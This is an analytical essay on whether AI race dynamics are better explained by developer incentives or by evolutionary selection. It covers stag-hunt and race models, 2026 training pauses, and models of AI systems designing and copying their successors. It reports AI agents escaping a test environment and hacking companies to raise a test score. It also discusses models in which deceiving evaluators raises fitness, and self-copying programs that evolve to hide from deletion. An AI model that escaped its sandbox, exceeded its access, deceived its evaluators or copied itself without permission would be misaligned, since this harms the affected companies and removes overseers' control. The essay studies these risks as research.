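The citizens in this country all behave alike, none needs to copy a more successful neighbor, and nobody dies while they all obey. The trap works without variation, copying or elimination, so it is not itself a case of natural selection.

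Alexander also describes traps in Darwinian terms, saying that competitors who sacrifice some value for an advantage prosper while those who refuse die out. This process can lead a population into a trap, but it isn't what keeps the citizens in theirs, and the remedies differ. The shocks would end tomorrow if every citizen learned tonight that all the others would stop then.

### A game for two developers

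Suppose two developers each decide whether to be careful, which means taking the time safety work requires, or fast, which means skipping that work. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 3 | 2 |

If both are careful, either one would lower its own payoff from 4 to 3 by speeding up. If both are fast, either one would lower its own payoff from 2 to 0 by slowing down alone. Both would prefer to be careful together, but they can get stuck being fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

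Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. On average, being careful earns 4*p* and being fast earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

The same numbers also describe selection in a large population of firms that never deliberate. Each firm is habitually careful or fast, firms meet in random pairs, and habits spread in proportion to what they earn. Now *p* is the share of careful firms. If it starts at 60 percent, careful firms earn 2.4 on average and fast ones 2.6, and after one round the careful share falls to 58 percent. If it starts at 70 percent, careful firms earn 2.8 and fast ones 2.7, and the share rises to 71 percent. Selection can therefore make caution more or less common, depending on how common it already is.

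The threshold is two thirds in both versions, but in one it is the probability a developer assigns to its rival being careful, and in the other it is the share of firms that are careful. Two developers who each put the chance of a careful rival at 60 percent will both be fast. If they then show each other their training schedules and the estimate rises to 80 percent, both will be careful, although no payoff has changed. Sharing schedules would not affect firms that act from habit. Someone would have to change their payoffs or get enough of them to become careful that the careful share passes two thirds.

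Here, restating the argument in terms of incentives suggests discussion, inspection and contracts as remedies, which the Darwinian version does not. These remedies work only on developers who think about what their rivals will do, but the heads of the largest AI companies plainly do.

### When trust is not enough

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a different comparison. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a developer facing a careful rival does better by being fast than by being careful too. Changing the 3 in the table to a 5 would make it a prisoner's dilemma. Being fast would then earn 5 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 0 against a fast one. A developer would be fast even if it were certain its rival would be careful, so better information would not help.

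A contract could help. If it imposed a penalty of 2 on a developer that sped past a careful rival, that developer's payoff would fall from 5 to 3, and the dilemma would become the stag hunt, where trust matters again. Someone would have to enforce the penalty, and a court or a government could do that more credibly than the developers themselves.

The kind of strategic game AI developers are in depends on what their leaders would choose if everyone else agreed to slow down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to answer nearly the same question, which thezvi credits to Alexander: would an indefinite pause be desirable if it included all the relevant parties? Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: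 authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely.

Only the first of these reasons would disappear if everyone paused. If the other two are enough to make Amodei not want a full stop, then no trap is keeping Anthropic from one. He does want the whole industry to go more slowly, though, and a trap may be preventing that.

### How a lead pays for safety

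Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

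Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then about what it can expect to earn. Letting the leader win would earn it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when:

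*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ ÷ *e*

The leader can keep its place only if its safety level is no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ ÷ *e*). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level that keeps it ahead is 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, that level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent. A leader that is ahead by more than *e* can be completely safe and still keep its place.

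The clause in Anthropic's policy about a significant lead follows similar reasoning. A developer that is far ahead can pause and still finish first, but one that is barely ahead would lose first place to a competitor that may be less careful. The real race is less final than the one in the model, since developers have repeatedly overtaken one another and those that fell behind are still in business.

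The dropped pledge supports the claim that Anthropic expected to lose too much by pausing alone. It is poor evidence that the market eliminates careful developers, because Anthropic stayed in business and people at the company chose to change the policy. The company may have had other reasons too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. That argument for not pausing in 2023 doesn't support continuing without adequate safeguards in 2026.

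### Slowing down in 2026

Five months after Anthropic weakened its pledge, OpenAI stopped some of its training. On July 21, the company disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause training.

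A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not promise to slow down or ask anyone else to do so immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

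That modest request makes sense for people in a stag hunt. A researcher who thinks her company should slow down only if others do would want a way for companies to stop together rather than demand that hers stop alone. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers because of the pause. Eight days after the release, Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises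 it's being responsible* (2026) reported that Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

OpenAI paused again later in September, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent exploited a gap in its internet restrictions during a training task and reached a public chatbot. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* relays OpenAI's statement that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Turkish technology site Webtekno reported in *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* that it was unclear at the beginning of December whether the pause had ended.

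On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. The company had also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website that quotes Amodei's essay, adds that Anthropic had stopped general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It also reports Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay.

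He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, for example, it would have given up nearly half of that lead.

### How much the pauses prove

The pauses count against the strongest version of Hendrycks's premise that competition will outweigh deliberate choice. Two of the leading developers stopped profitable work while rivals continued, even though no law required them to stop.

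OpenAI's pauses are the weaker evidence of restraint, because they followed accidents. A company whose agents have just broken into other businesses has lawsuits and regulators to worry about, and it can't sell a model it can't keep inside a test environment. Stopping for a few weeks may have been the cheapest way to fix the problem. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence if, as Amodei says, no incident prompted it. But Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution may help the sale.

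The race model suggests another reason for doubt. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress and that others would struggle to catch up. If he is right, the developers that slowed down were the ones far enough ahead to do so without losing their lead. Both the model and the weakened pledge allow for that kind of caution, but a six-week pause by a developer in third place would be more surprising.

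Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count. Google may have slowed its training without announcing it, since a company can release finished models without training new ones. But a rival reading the news would have had no reason to think it had.

### Why announcements are cheap

OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In the two-developer game, this means it doesn't know *p*. A rival could announce that it is being careful, and in September several did something close to that. Altman agreed with Amodei that developers should pace the frontier, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

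The game theorist Robert Aumann explained in 1990 why such statements may carry little information. In the stag hunt above, a developer that plans to be fast earns 3 if its rival is careful and only 2 if the rival is fast. It therefore wants the rival to be careful whatever its own plans are, and would make the same announcement either way. Musk's support was compatible with changing very little. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he also said research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

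Amodei's proposal deals with this problem by starting with inspection. In September he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with much the same access as employees. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The next steps in Amodei's plan are common standards and limits among developers in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

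Inspections help more when evaluators can see more. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is careful, and should be careful itself only if that chance is above two thirds. Evaluators always clear a careful company, and they mistakenly clear a fast one 20 percent of the time. If they clear the rival, the chance that it is careful rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88 percent, so the developer should be careful too. If poor access means that they clear fast companies 80 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 65 percent, and the developer should still be fast.

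Although thezvi welcomes both companies' commitments, he writes that neither has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. Amodei says only that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

Measuring capability is another problem. Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. They wanted shared standards so that more cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage. They favored basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that developers would find it hard to compare their scores, and outsiders cannot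 check the ones OpenAI published, Webtekno notes.

Better measurements of capability could even do harm. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger in their model grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind can tell whether cutting its safety would win the race, which it couldn't do without knowing the size of the gap. In the stag hunt, it helps instead to know whether a rival is careful, and a developer could let evaluators confirm that without publishing how good its models are.

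Trust is also harder to build among many developers. Suppose that a single fast rival reduces a careful developer's payoff to 0. If there are two rivals, each careful with a probability of 80 percent and deciding independently, the chance that both are careful is 64 percent, which is below two thirds. With four rivals, each would have to be careful with a probability of about 90 percent for the chance that all are careful to reach two thirds. Governments also influence whether developers slow down. President Trump rejected slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto recounts.

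### Rewarding the careful developer

Amodei thinks a careful company can also change its rivals' incentives. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

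If a careful developer facing a fast one attracts enough good staff, its payoff in the game might rise from 0 to 1. Being careful would then earn 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which beats being fast when *p* is above one half. Developers would therefore need less trust in each other than before, but if both are fast, neither would gain by becoming careful alone.

thezvi raises two objections. A candidate may praise a practice mainly because she wants to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the company she turned down about how much recruits care. He also argues that Anthropic, by racing toward superintelligence, leads others to race too. He thinks this is a poor bargain, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards inadequate and because it could set an example from second place. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says that a race to the top works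 less well for a company that isn't leading.

### When it does not matter who takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to the same result whichever agents take part. In one of his stories, companies hand over work and then management to AI, as in Hendrycks's story, and the automated companies come to trade mostly with one another. People can no longer follow or stop what the companies do, and production eventually uses up things people need to live, such as drinking water and oxygen. If one company refused to automate, others would take its business and the story would end the same way.

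Critch's idea suggests testing whether the result changes when one participant is replaced. In the prisoner's dilemma, it barely does. If the replacement is a developer that is careful no matter what, its rival will still be fast and get a payoff of 5. In the stag hunt, the rival will also be careful once it knows about the replacement, because it prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 3.

The 2023 pledge could have worked this way if rivals had believed that Anthropic would keep it whatever the consequences, and if they were in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to pause if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have welcomed Anthropic's pause and continued their own work. Whether Anthropic was right to weaken the pledge therefore depends partly on what its rivals wanted, which it also could not observe.

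Critch's description fits the history of the pledge fairly well. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to put more weight on safety, and five years later the company decided that it could not promise to stop while a rival was close behind. The description fits the events of the autumn less well, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google faced much the same competition but did not all behave the same way.

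Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If a rival has released a clearly better model by then, the decision will test Anthropic's restraint more than the first six weeks did.

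## AI systems that help decide which AI systems are built and copied

Anthropic waits 14 days before it lets a new model help build its successors, which suggests that people no longer do all the work of designing AI. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, wrote in April 2026 that AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation. If they also begin to influence which systems get computing power, an explanation that mentions only firms, states and users may leave out part of how systems are chosen.

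A company that sells a translation program could get new versions of it in several ways:

- Engineers write a new version, test it and release it.
- The current version writes ten candidates, and the engineers run the one that translates best.
- The current version writes the candidates and also chooses among them, following a plan of its own.
- A copy gets onto computers that the company doesn't control and keeps copying itself without any plan. The copies that nobody deletes remain.

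When engineers write the candidate AI systems and choose among them, their wishes and beliefs explain the result. If an AI program writes the candidates and engineers choose, the engineers' wishes explain which candidate won, but not why those candidates were available. If the program also chooses, incentives may still explain the result, but the program is now the actor, so a restatement limited to firms, states and users fails. When copies spread without anyone planning it, blind selection explains which traits become common.

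In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the first with domestication and the second with blind selection.

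Dogs are domesticated and viruses evolve by blind selection, but an AI that chooses its own successors fits neither category. No person controls its reproduction, and the selection isn't blind if the AI foresees what its choices will lead to.

### A tree of possible programs

Harris modeled the case in which AI designs its successors and people allocate the computing power. The usual mathematics of evolution doesn't fit this case well. A mutation usually makes a small change to DNA that a later mutation can reverse, but an AI may propose a successor that has little in common with itself, and its descendants will practically never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore represented the possible programs as an endless tree, in which each program branches into the successors it might propose.

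Two sets of numbers determine which branches grow. The first set is the design probabilities, meaning how likely each program is to propose each possible successor. People don't control these. Harris treats them as mechanical consequences of the code and the computer, and considers it unhelpful here to credit the programs with intentions. The second is each program's fitness, which is how much computing power people give its successors.

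Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 and program B has a fitness of 2. A translates very well, but the successors it designs have a fitness of only 1, and so do the successors they design. B's successors all have a fitness of 2.

| Generation | Size of A's line | Size of B's line | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 73% |

People gave program A more computing power because it did better work, but program B's line took over because B was the better designer. Nobody had tested either program's ability to design.

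Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's descendants its lineage exponent. To calculate it, one takes the average fitness of the descendants in each generation, multiplies these averages together, and takes the root that corresponds to the number of generations:

g = limit of (f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₛ₋₁)^(1/s) as the number of generations s grows

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2. Uneven growth lowers the exponent. If a line's average fitness alternates between 1 and 4, the line quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A line with a steady average of 2.2 multiplies by 4.84 in that time and will eventually outnumber the first, even though the first has a higher ordinary average of 2.5.

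A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes everything the descendant produces. In trees where every line has a settled growth rate, a branch whose exponent has fallen below the original program's may do well for a while, but its share of the population eventually shrinks to zero.

Fitness won't necessarily improve when programs propose their own successors. If each program proposes only one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness declines forever and people have nothing better to run. Biologists can rely on Fisher's theorem, which Harris derives from the Price equation, but the theorem rules out a fall in average fitness only if offspring match their parents.

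### Keeping a copy of what works

Harris's locking condition provides the missing guarantee. It requires every program to have at least some fixed chance of proposing a locked copy of itself. The locked copy has the same fitness as the original and proposes only copies of itself. A developer does something similar by keeping an old version in service while trying new ones.

Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 makes locked copies 10 percent of the time, and its other successors have a fitness of 1. The average fitness in the next generation is 1.1. The number of locked copies then doubles each generation while the number of others stays constant, so locked copies make up 64 percent of the population after five generations and 98 percent after ten. By then the average fitness is 1.98.

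Harris proves that under this condition, average fitness approaches the highest value the tree allows, if there is an upper limit. A weaker condition, that each program has some chance of proposing a successor at least as good as itself, guarantees much less. If that chance is 10 percent and the highest possible fitness is 5, the guaranteed long-run growth factor is only 0.5, so the population could halve every generation.

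High average fitness also doesn't make the population safe if a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe. Harris can promise good average results for people only if usefulness depends smoothly on fitness and no program can do unlimited harm.

### When fooling the evaluators pays

To study deception, Harris splits a program's fitness into two parts, one from real capability and one from misleading the people who evaluate it. He assumes that the two parts add together and that programs pass them on independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse at designing capable successors. If the locking condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, the population approaches the maximum of both parts.

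For example, suppose capability can add up to 6 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. An honest program of the highest capability has a fitness of 6, and an equally capable deceptive one has a fitness of 8. If deceivers start as 1 percent of the population, they will make up about 15 percent after ten generations and 76 percent after twenty. In this model, greater capability never reduces the fitness a program gains by deceiving.

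The result depends largely on the model's assumptions. Deception helps a program because the model adds it to fitness and assumes it takes no effort. If deceiving people took so much effort that a program's capability contributed only 3, its total would be 5 and the honest program would win. Evaluators who caught a deceiver could also refuse to run its successors. How often they catch one depends on the evaluators, and the model doesn't specify it.

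Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgment. This could remove the pressure to deceive people, but he acknowledges that programs might still find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted. The boat in Hendrycks's example did this when it circled for points, with no human judging it.

The deception result is easy to restate as an incentive claim. If people give computing power to programs that seem useful, some of the programs they get will only seem useful. The restatement also keeps the remedy's focus on how evaluators reward programs.

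The competition between A and B is harder to restate. Someone who knew only what people wanted and rewarded would expect A's line to win. To predict that B's line will take over, they would also need to know what kind of successor each program tends to propose. If the developers know this, they can reward programs for their successors' work, and the developers' aims and beliefs are then enough to explain the outcome. If they don't know, they select for B's line unknowingly, like the gardener whose mowing favors short dandelions.

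Harris notes that the programs in his model don't communicate, form alliances or react to what people do, and can't combine code from different lines. Real developers constantly borrow from one another, as Boudry and Friederich pointed out in criticizing Hendrycks, so a good design could spread from A's line to B's without either line taking over.

### Helping people as insurance

In Harris's model, people alone determine fitness. Lo and Zhao, both at MIT, asked in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) what happens when AI can reproduce on its own but still needs people's help after a disaster. They begin with another line from Samuel Butler's letter, in which he writes that "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", because the machines would depend on us.

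Lo and Zhao argue that AI models' dependence on people isn't enough to make selection favor models that help people. Suppose one family of models improves public health, and a healthier population builds more data centers. If every family can use those data centers, the helpful family's competitors share the benefit without doing the work. Selection will favor helping only if people give the helpful models something they don't give the others.

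In the model, that something is repair. Lo and Zhao call copies of AI that share a heritable way of behaving a lineage. These copies often share weights and infrastructure too, so a single fault can stop them all. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it had roughly 10,000 agents working at once on a famous mathematics problem in September 2026. A simple version of the model works like this:

1. In each cycle of training and deployment, an "aligned" copy spends a tenth of its resources on helping people. A "self-directed" copy spends everything on making more copies.
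2. In a normal cycle, a self-directed copy leaves 2 successors and an aligned copy leaves 1.8.
3. In one cycle out of 20, a shared failure stops every copy in the lineage.
4. People then restore each aligned copy, which leaves 1 successor. They restore no self-directed copies, and those leave none.

A lineage can contain both kinds of copy. After 19 normal cycles and one failure, its size depends on the mix:

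| Share of copies that are aligned | Size compared with a fully aligned lineage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1.40 |
| 100% | 1 |

Selection favors a lineage in which half the copies help people. The fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the failure destroys it, while the fully aligned lineage survives intact but gives up growth for more protection than it needs.

The insurance is an incentive only for the lineage as a whole, because one failure can destroy every self-directed copy at once. On average, a self-directed copy leaves 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 successors per cycle, while an aligned copy leaves 0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.76, so a copy that tried to maximize its own average number of successors would never help anyone.

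If a developer owned the lineage and wanted the highest long-run growth, it would choose the 50 percent mix deliberately, and restating the argument in terms of incentives would leave nothing out. But in Lo and Zhao's model, the mix can prevail without anyone choosing it, because lineages with other mixes grow more slowly or disappear. The surviving AI may look as though it had deliberately hedged against risk.

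### When people misjudge, and when AI can repair itself

People in the model may also restore the wrong copies. Targeting accuracy, *s*, is the chance that they restore an aligned copy after a failure, and they restore a self-directed one with a chance of 1 − *s*. AI may also be able to recover partly on its own. If *p* is the chance of a shared failure, *c* is the cost of helping, and *a* is AI's own capacity for recovery divided by what people can provide, then selection favors this share of aligned copies:

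*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

A result below zero means that selection favors no alignment, and a result above one means full alignment. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for help that reaches self-directed copies anyway, and the last subtracts for AI's ability to do without people. With a failure in one cycle out of 20 and a cost of 10 percent, the formula gives these results:

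| Targeting accuracy | AI's own recovery, relative to people's help | Favored share of aligned copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 90% | 25% | 8% |
| 74% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 53% | 0 |

Here, people must restore the right copies about three times out of four for any helping to be worthwhile, an accuracy that would usually count as fairly good. If failures happen only once in 50 cycles, people must be right about 86 percent of the time, even when AI can't recover at all without them. At that failure rate, even if people judge perfectly, alignment disappears once AI can provide about 20 percent as much recovery as people can.

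People can improve matters by rewarding aligned copies in normal times too. If they correctly identify which copies are aligned in 90 percent of cases, a reward worth 12.5 percent of a copy's normal output makes up for the 10 percent it loses by helping. Selection then favors full alignment, because aligned copies do at least as well in normal cycles and better after a failure. This part of the model is very close to the economic claim that people get more of what they pay for, provided they can recognize it.

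The model assumes that copies act independently, so half of them can help people while the other half don't. But copies of one AI system may well behave alike. If they always acted together, mixing the two behaviors would give no protection, and selection would generally favor a lineage whose copies all help or one whose copies never do.

### How the dependence can end

Lo and Zhao also ask whether AI would keep depending on people. A lineage could spend resources on its own backups instead of on helping people. If people's judgment is 95 percent accurate and helping takes 10 percent of the lineage's resources, each unit spent on helping brings nine units of recovery after a failure. Once a unit spent on backups brings more than nine, selection favors spending nothing on people. The change is sudden because any resources still spent on helping would bring less recovery than the same resources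 spent on backups.

Growth in the number of copies can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore 1,000 copies after a failure, and each copy's own backup is worth a tenth as much as a successor. With 1,000 copies and perfect judgment, selection favors about 40 percent of them helping. With 4,000 copies, people can restore only a quarter of them, and the favored share falls to 12 percent. With 6,000 copies, it is zero.

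People may also stop judging AI carefully. Evaluations cost money, and if everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, each person would prefer that someone else pay. Lo and Zhao model careful judgment as a heritable trait that varies among people, and selection eliminates it when its benefits are entirely shared. This mechanism seems unnecessarily slow, since a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years and a city can cancel its evaluation budget in a day. An explanation based on incentives predicts the problem sooner and suggests the usual remedy of making everyone contribute.

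Even if selection continues to favor some alignment, that amount may not be enough for people. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao assumed that people would need help from roughly a third of AI copies once AI became very numerous. Two runs started in the same state and differed only in the timing of shared failures. In one, five early failures held AI back. This gave the human population time to grow and provide more repairs, which made helping people more worthwhile. In the other, there was only one early failure, so AI grew too quickly and the human population dwindled toward zero. People came out ahead in 52 percent of 1,000 such runs.

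These odds depend on numbers that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration and that nobody has measured. They also assume that self-directed AI harms human population growth. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

The results about dependence are more useful because they don't require exact numbers. If AI can't recover at all without people, it can't eliminate them in this model. As the human population shrinks, repairs become scarcer, later failures damage AI more, and people can recover. An incentive restatement limited to "AI needs people, so it will treat them well" would miss this protection, which works even when AI treats people badly.

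### An AI that plans its own successors

The AI in both models follows no strategy. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. They apply this to human developers, but it should also apply to an AI that can plan. An AI that could foresee how competition might change its successors would have a reason to prevent changes it didn't want rather than leave them to blind selection.

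Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply, aims to keep the water clean, and is allowed to design its own replacement. If it plans well, it will test the candidates and discard any that care more about getting copied than about the water. To predict what the next system will be like, one would look at the current system's goal. This is still an incentive explanation, although the actor is an AI rather than a firm, state or user.

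If an AI with a harmful aim plans which systems are built and copied, it may preserve that aim more reliably than blind natural selection would. The usual remedies, such as fines, may also stop working. A fine changes a company's decision because the company wants money, but it will change the AI's decision only if it takes away something the AI needs for its plan.

Competition can still frustrate planners. Suppose two AIs control their own computing power, and one uses a tenth of it to check its successors. The careful AI's line grows by a factor of 1.8 each generation, while its rival's doubles. After ten generations the rival's line is nearly three times as large. The careful AI may foresee this and check less, just as a developer might when racing to build a better model. An incentive explanation can describe this trap by treating the AIs as the players.

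In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that AI has the aims this explanation requires. He contrasts animals, which have lasting drives tied to keeping themselves alive, with programs, which have narrow targets that depend on their task and stay idle indefinitely if nobody gives them one. He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that many AI products combine dozens of models that each run briefly, with no lasting entity behind them.

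Boudry argues that a language model that misleads people only appears to deceive, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in misleading them. This is doubtful as a general claim about AI, because training on users' approval can spread misleading answers, as it can spread flattery, without giving the chatbot any stake in them. Boudry may be right about the chatbot's motives but underestimate how common such answers could become.

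He quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which replied that people in AI laboratories attribute motives to AI because doing so helps them predict its behavior. An incentive explanation requires only that an AI have an aim steady enough to predict its choices in new situations, whether or not it has feelings.

Developers could test whether an AI aims to have successors that resemble it by asking it to choose between a candidate that scores 95 on the assigned task and one that scores 90 but shares some irrelevant habit with the AI. If it keeps choosing the similar candidate when they change the task and the wording, a preference for similar successors is a good explanation. If its choice changes with the wording, its training and instructions probably explain the choice better than any plan does.

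### Copies that spread without a plan

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses the word "feral" for domesticated animals that escape and regain their autonomy. An AI program would be feral in this sense if it copied itself onto computers whose owners hadn't agreed to run it, even if it didn't understand what it was doing.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of such a program. Each week every copy becomes two, and the owners of the computers find and delete 60 percent of them, so the population shrinks by a fifth. A copying error also produces one variant that is harder to find. Owners delete only 40 percent of its copies, so its numbers grow by a fifth each week.

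| Week | Original program | Variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 107 | 6 | 114 |
| 18 | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| 40 | 0 | 1,470 | 1,470 |

The owners tried to get rid of the program and were left with a version that is better at hiding. Their goal explains why they deleted copies, but not why the remaining copies are hard to find. As on the lawn, that requires a filter explanation. This explanation also suggests that the owners need a way to detect the variant, since deleting more of the copies they already know how to find would not help.

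*Evolvable AI* claims in its abstract that selfish copying in open environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. The paper draws on decades of experiments with digital evolution. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could also pass on traits acquired during its lifetime and improve by design instead of waiting for beneficial mutations. This would make improvement faster but the process less like blind selection, since a program that designs better versions of itself may be following a plan.

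Boudry accepts that self-copying programs, like viruses, could cause havoc without wanting anything, and he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also draws some reassurance from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, viruses often become less deadly over time, and one side seldom wins an evolutionary arms race for good. He expects people to use domesticated AI to hunt feral AI.

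Lo and Zhao's results make the comparison with parasites less reassuring. A parasite that kills every host has nowhere left to live. A program that needs people to maintain its computers is in a similar position, unlike one that could maintain them itself. The comparison therefore supports caution about giving AI control of its own electricity and repairs more than it supports confidence that feral AI would turn out mild.

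### How close AI is to evolving on its own

In the summer of 2026, PNAS published a short commentary by Boudry on *Evolvable AI*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thought the paper exaggerated how near it was. He had made the same judgment in Quillette in May. *Evolvable AI* had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind Covid came from a lineage that wild selection had shaped for hundreds of millions of years, while people had always controlled AI.

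In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that the comparison was about prevention. They argued that people knew how new animal diseases could arise and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry replied that regulation would have lowered the risk but not removed it, and that he doubted anyone had known every route.

His point about ancestry is good evidence that today's AI has not acquired a drive to reproduce through long competition in the wild, but weaker evidence that an escaped AI would be harmless. A virus needs long selection to become good at entering cells, but an AI may be good at entering computers because its developers trained it to find security flaws.

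Müller and colleagues also argue that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behavior, so even careful breeding may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies again that breeders succeeded without knowing any genetics, but this doesn't show that breeding will catch very rare faults. If an AI fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, a tester who watches 100,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no catastrophic failure. Breeders would also be likely to miss the fault in a dog that attacks once in a million walks, but that dog would harm far fewer people.

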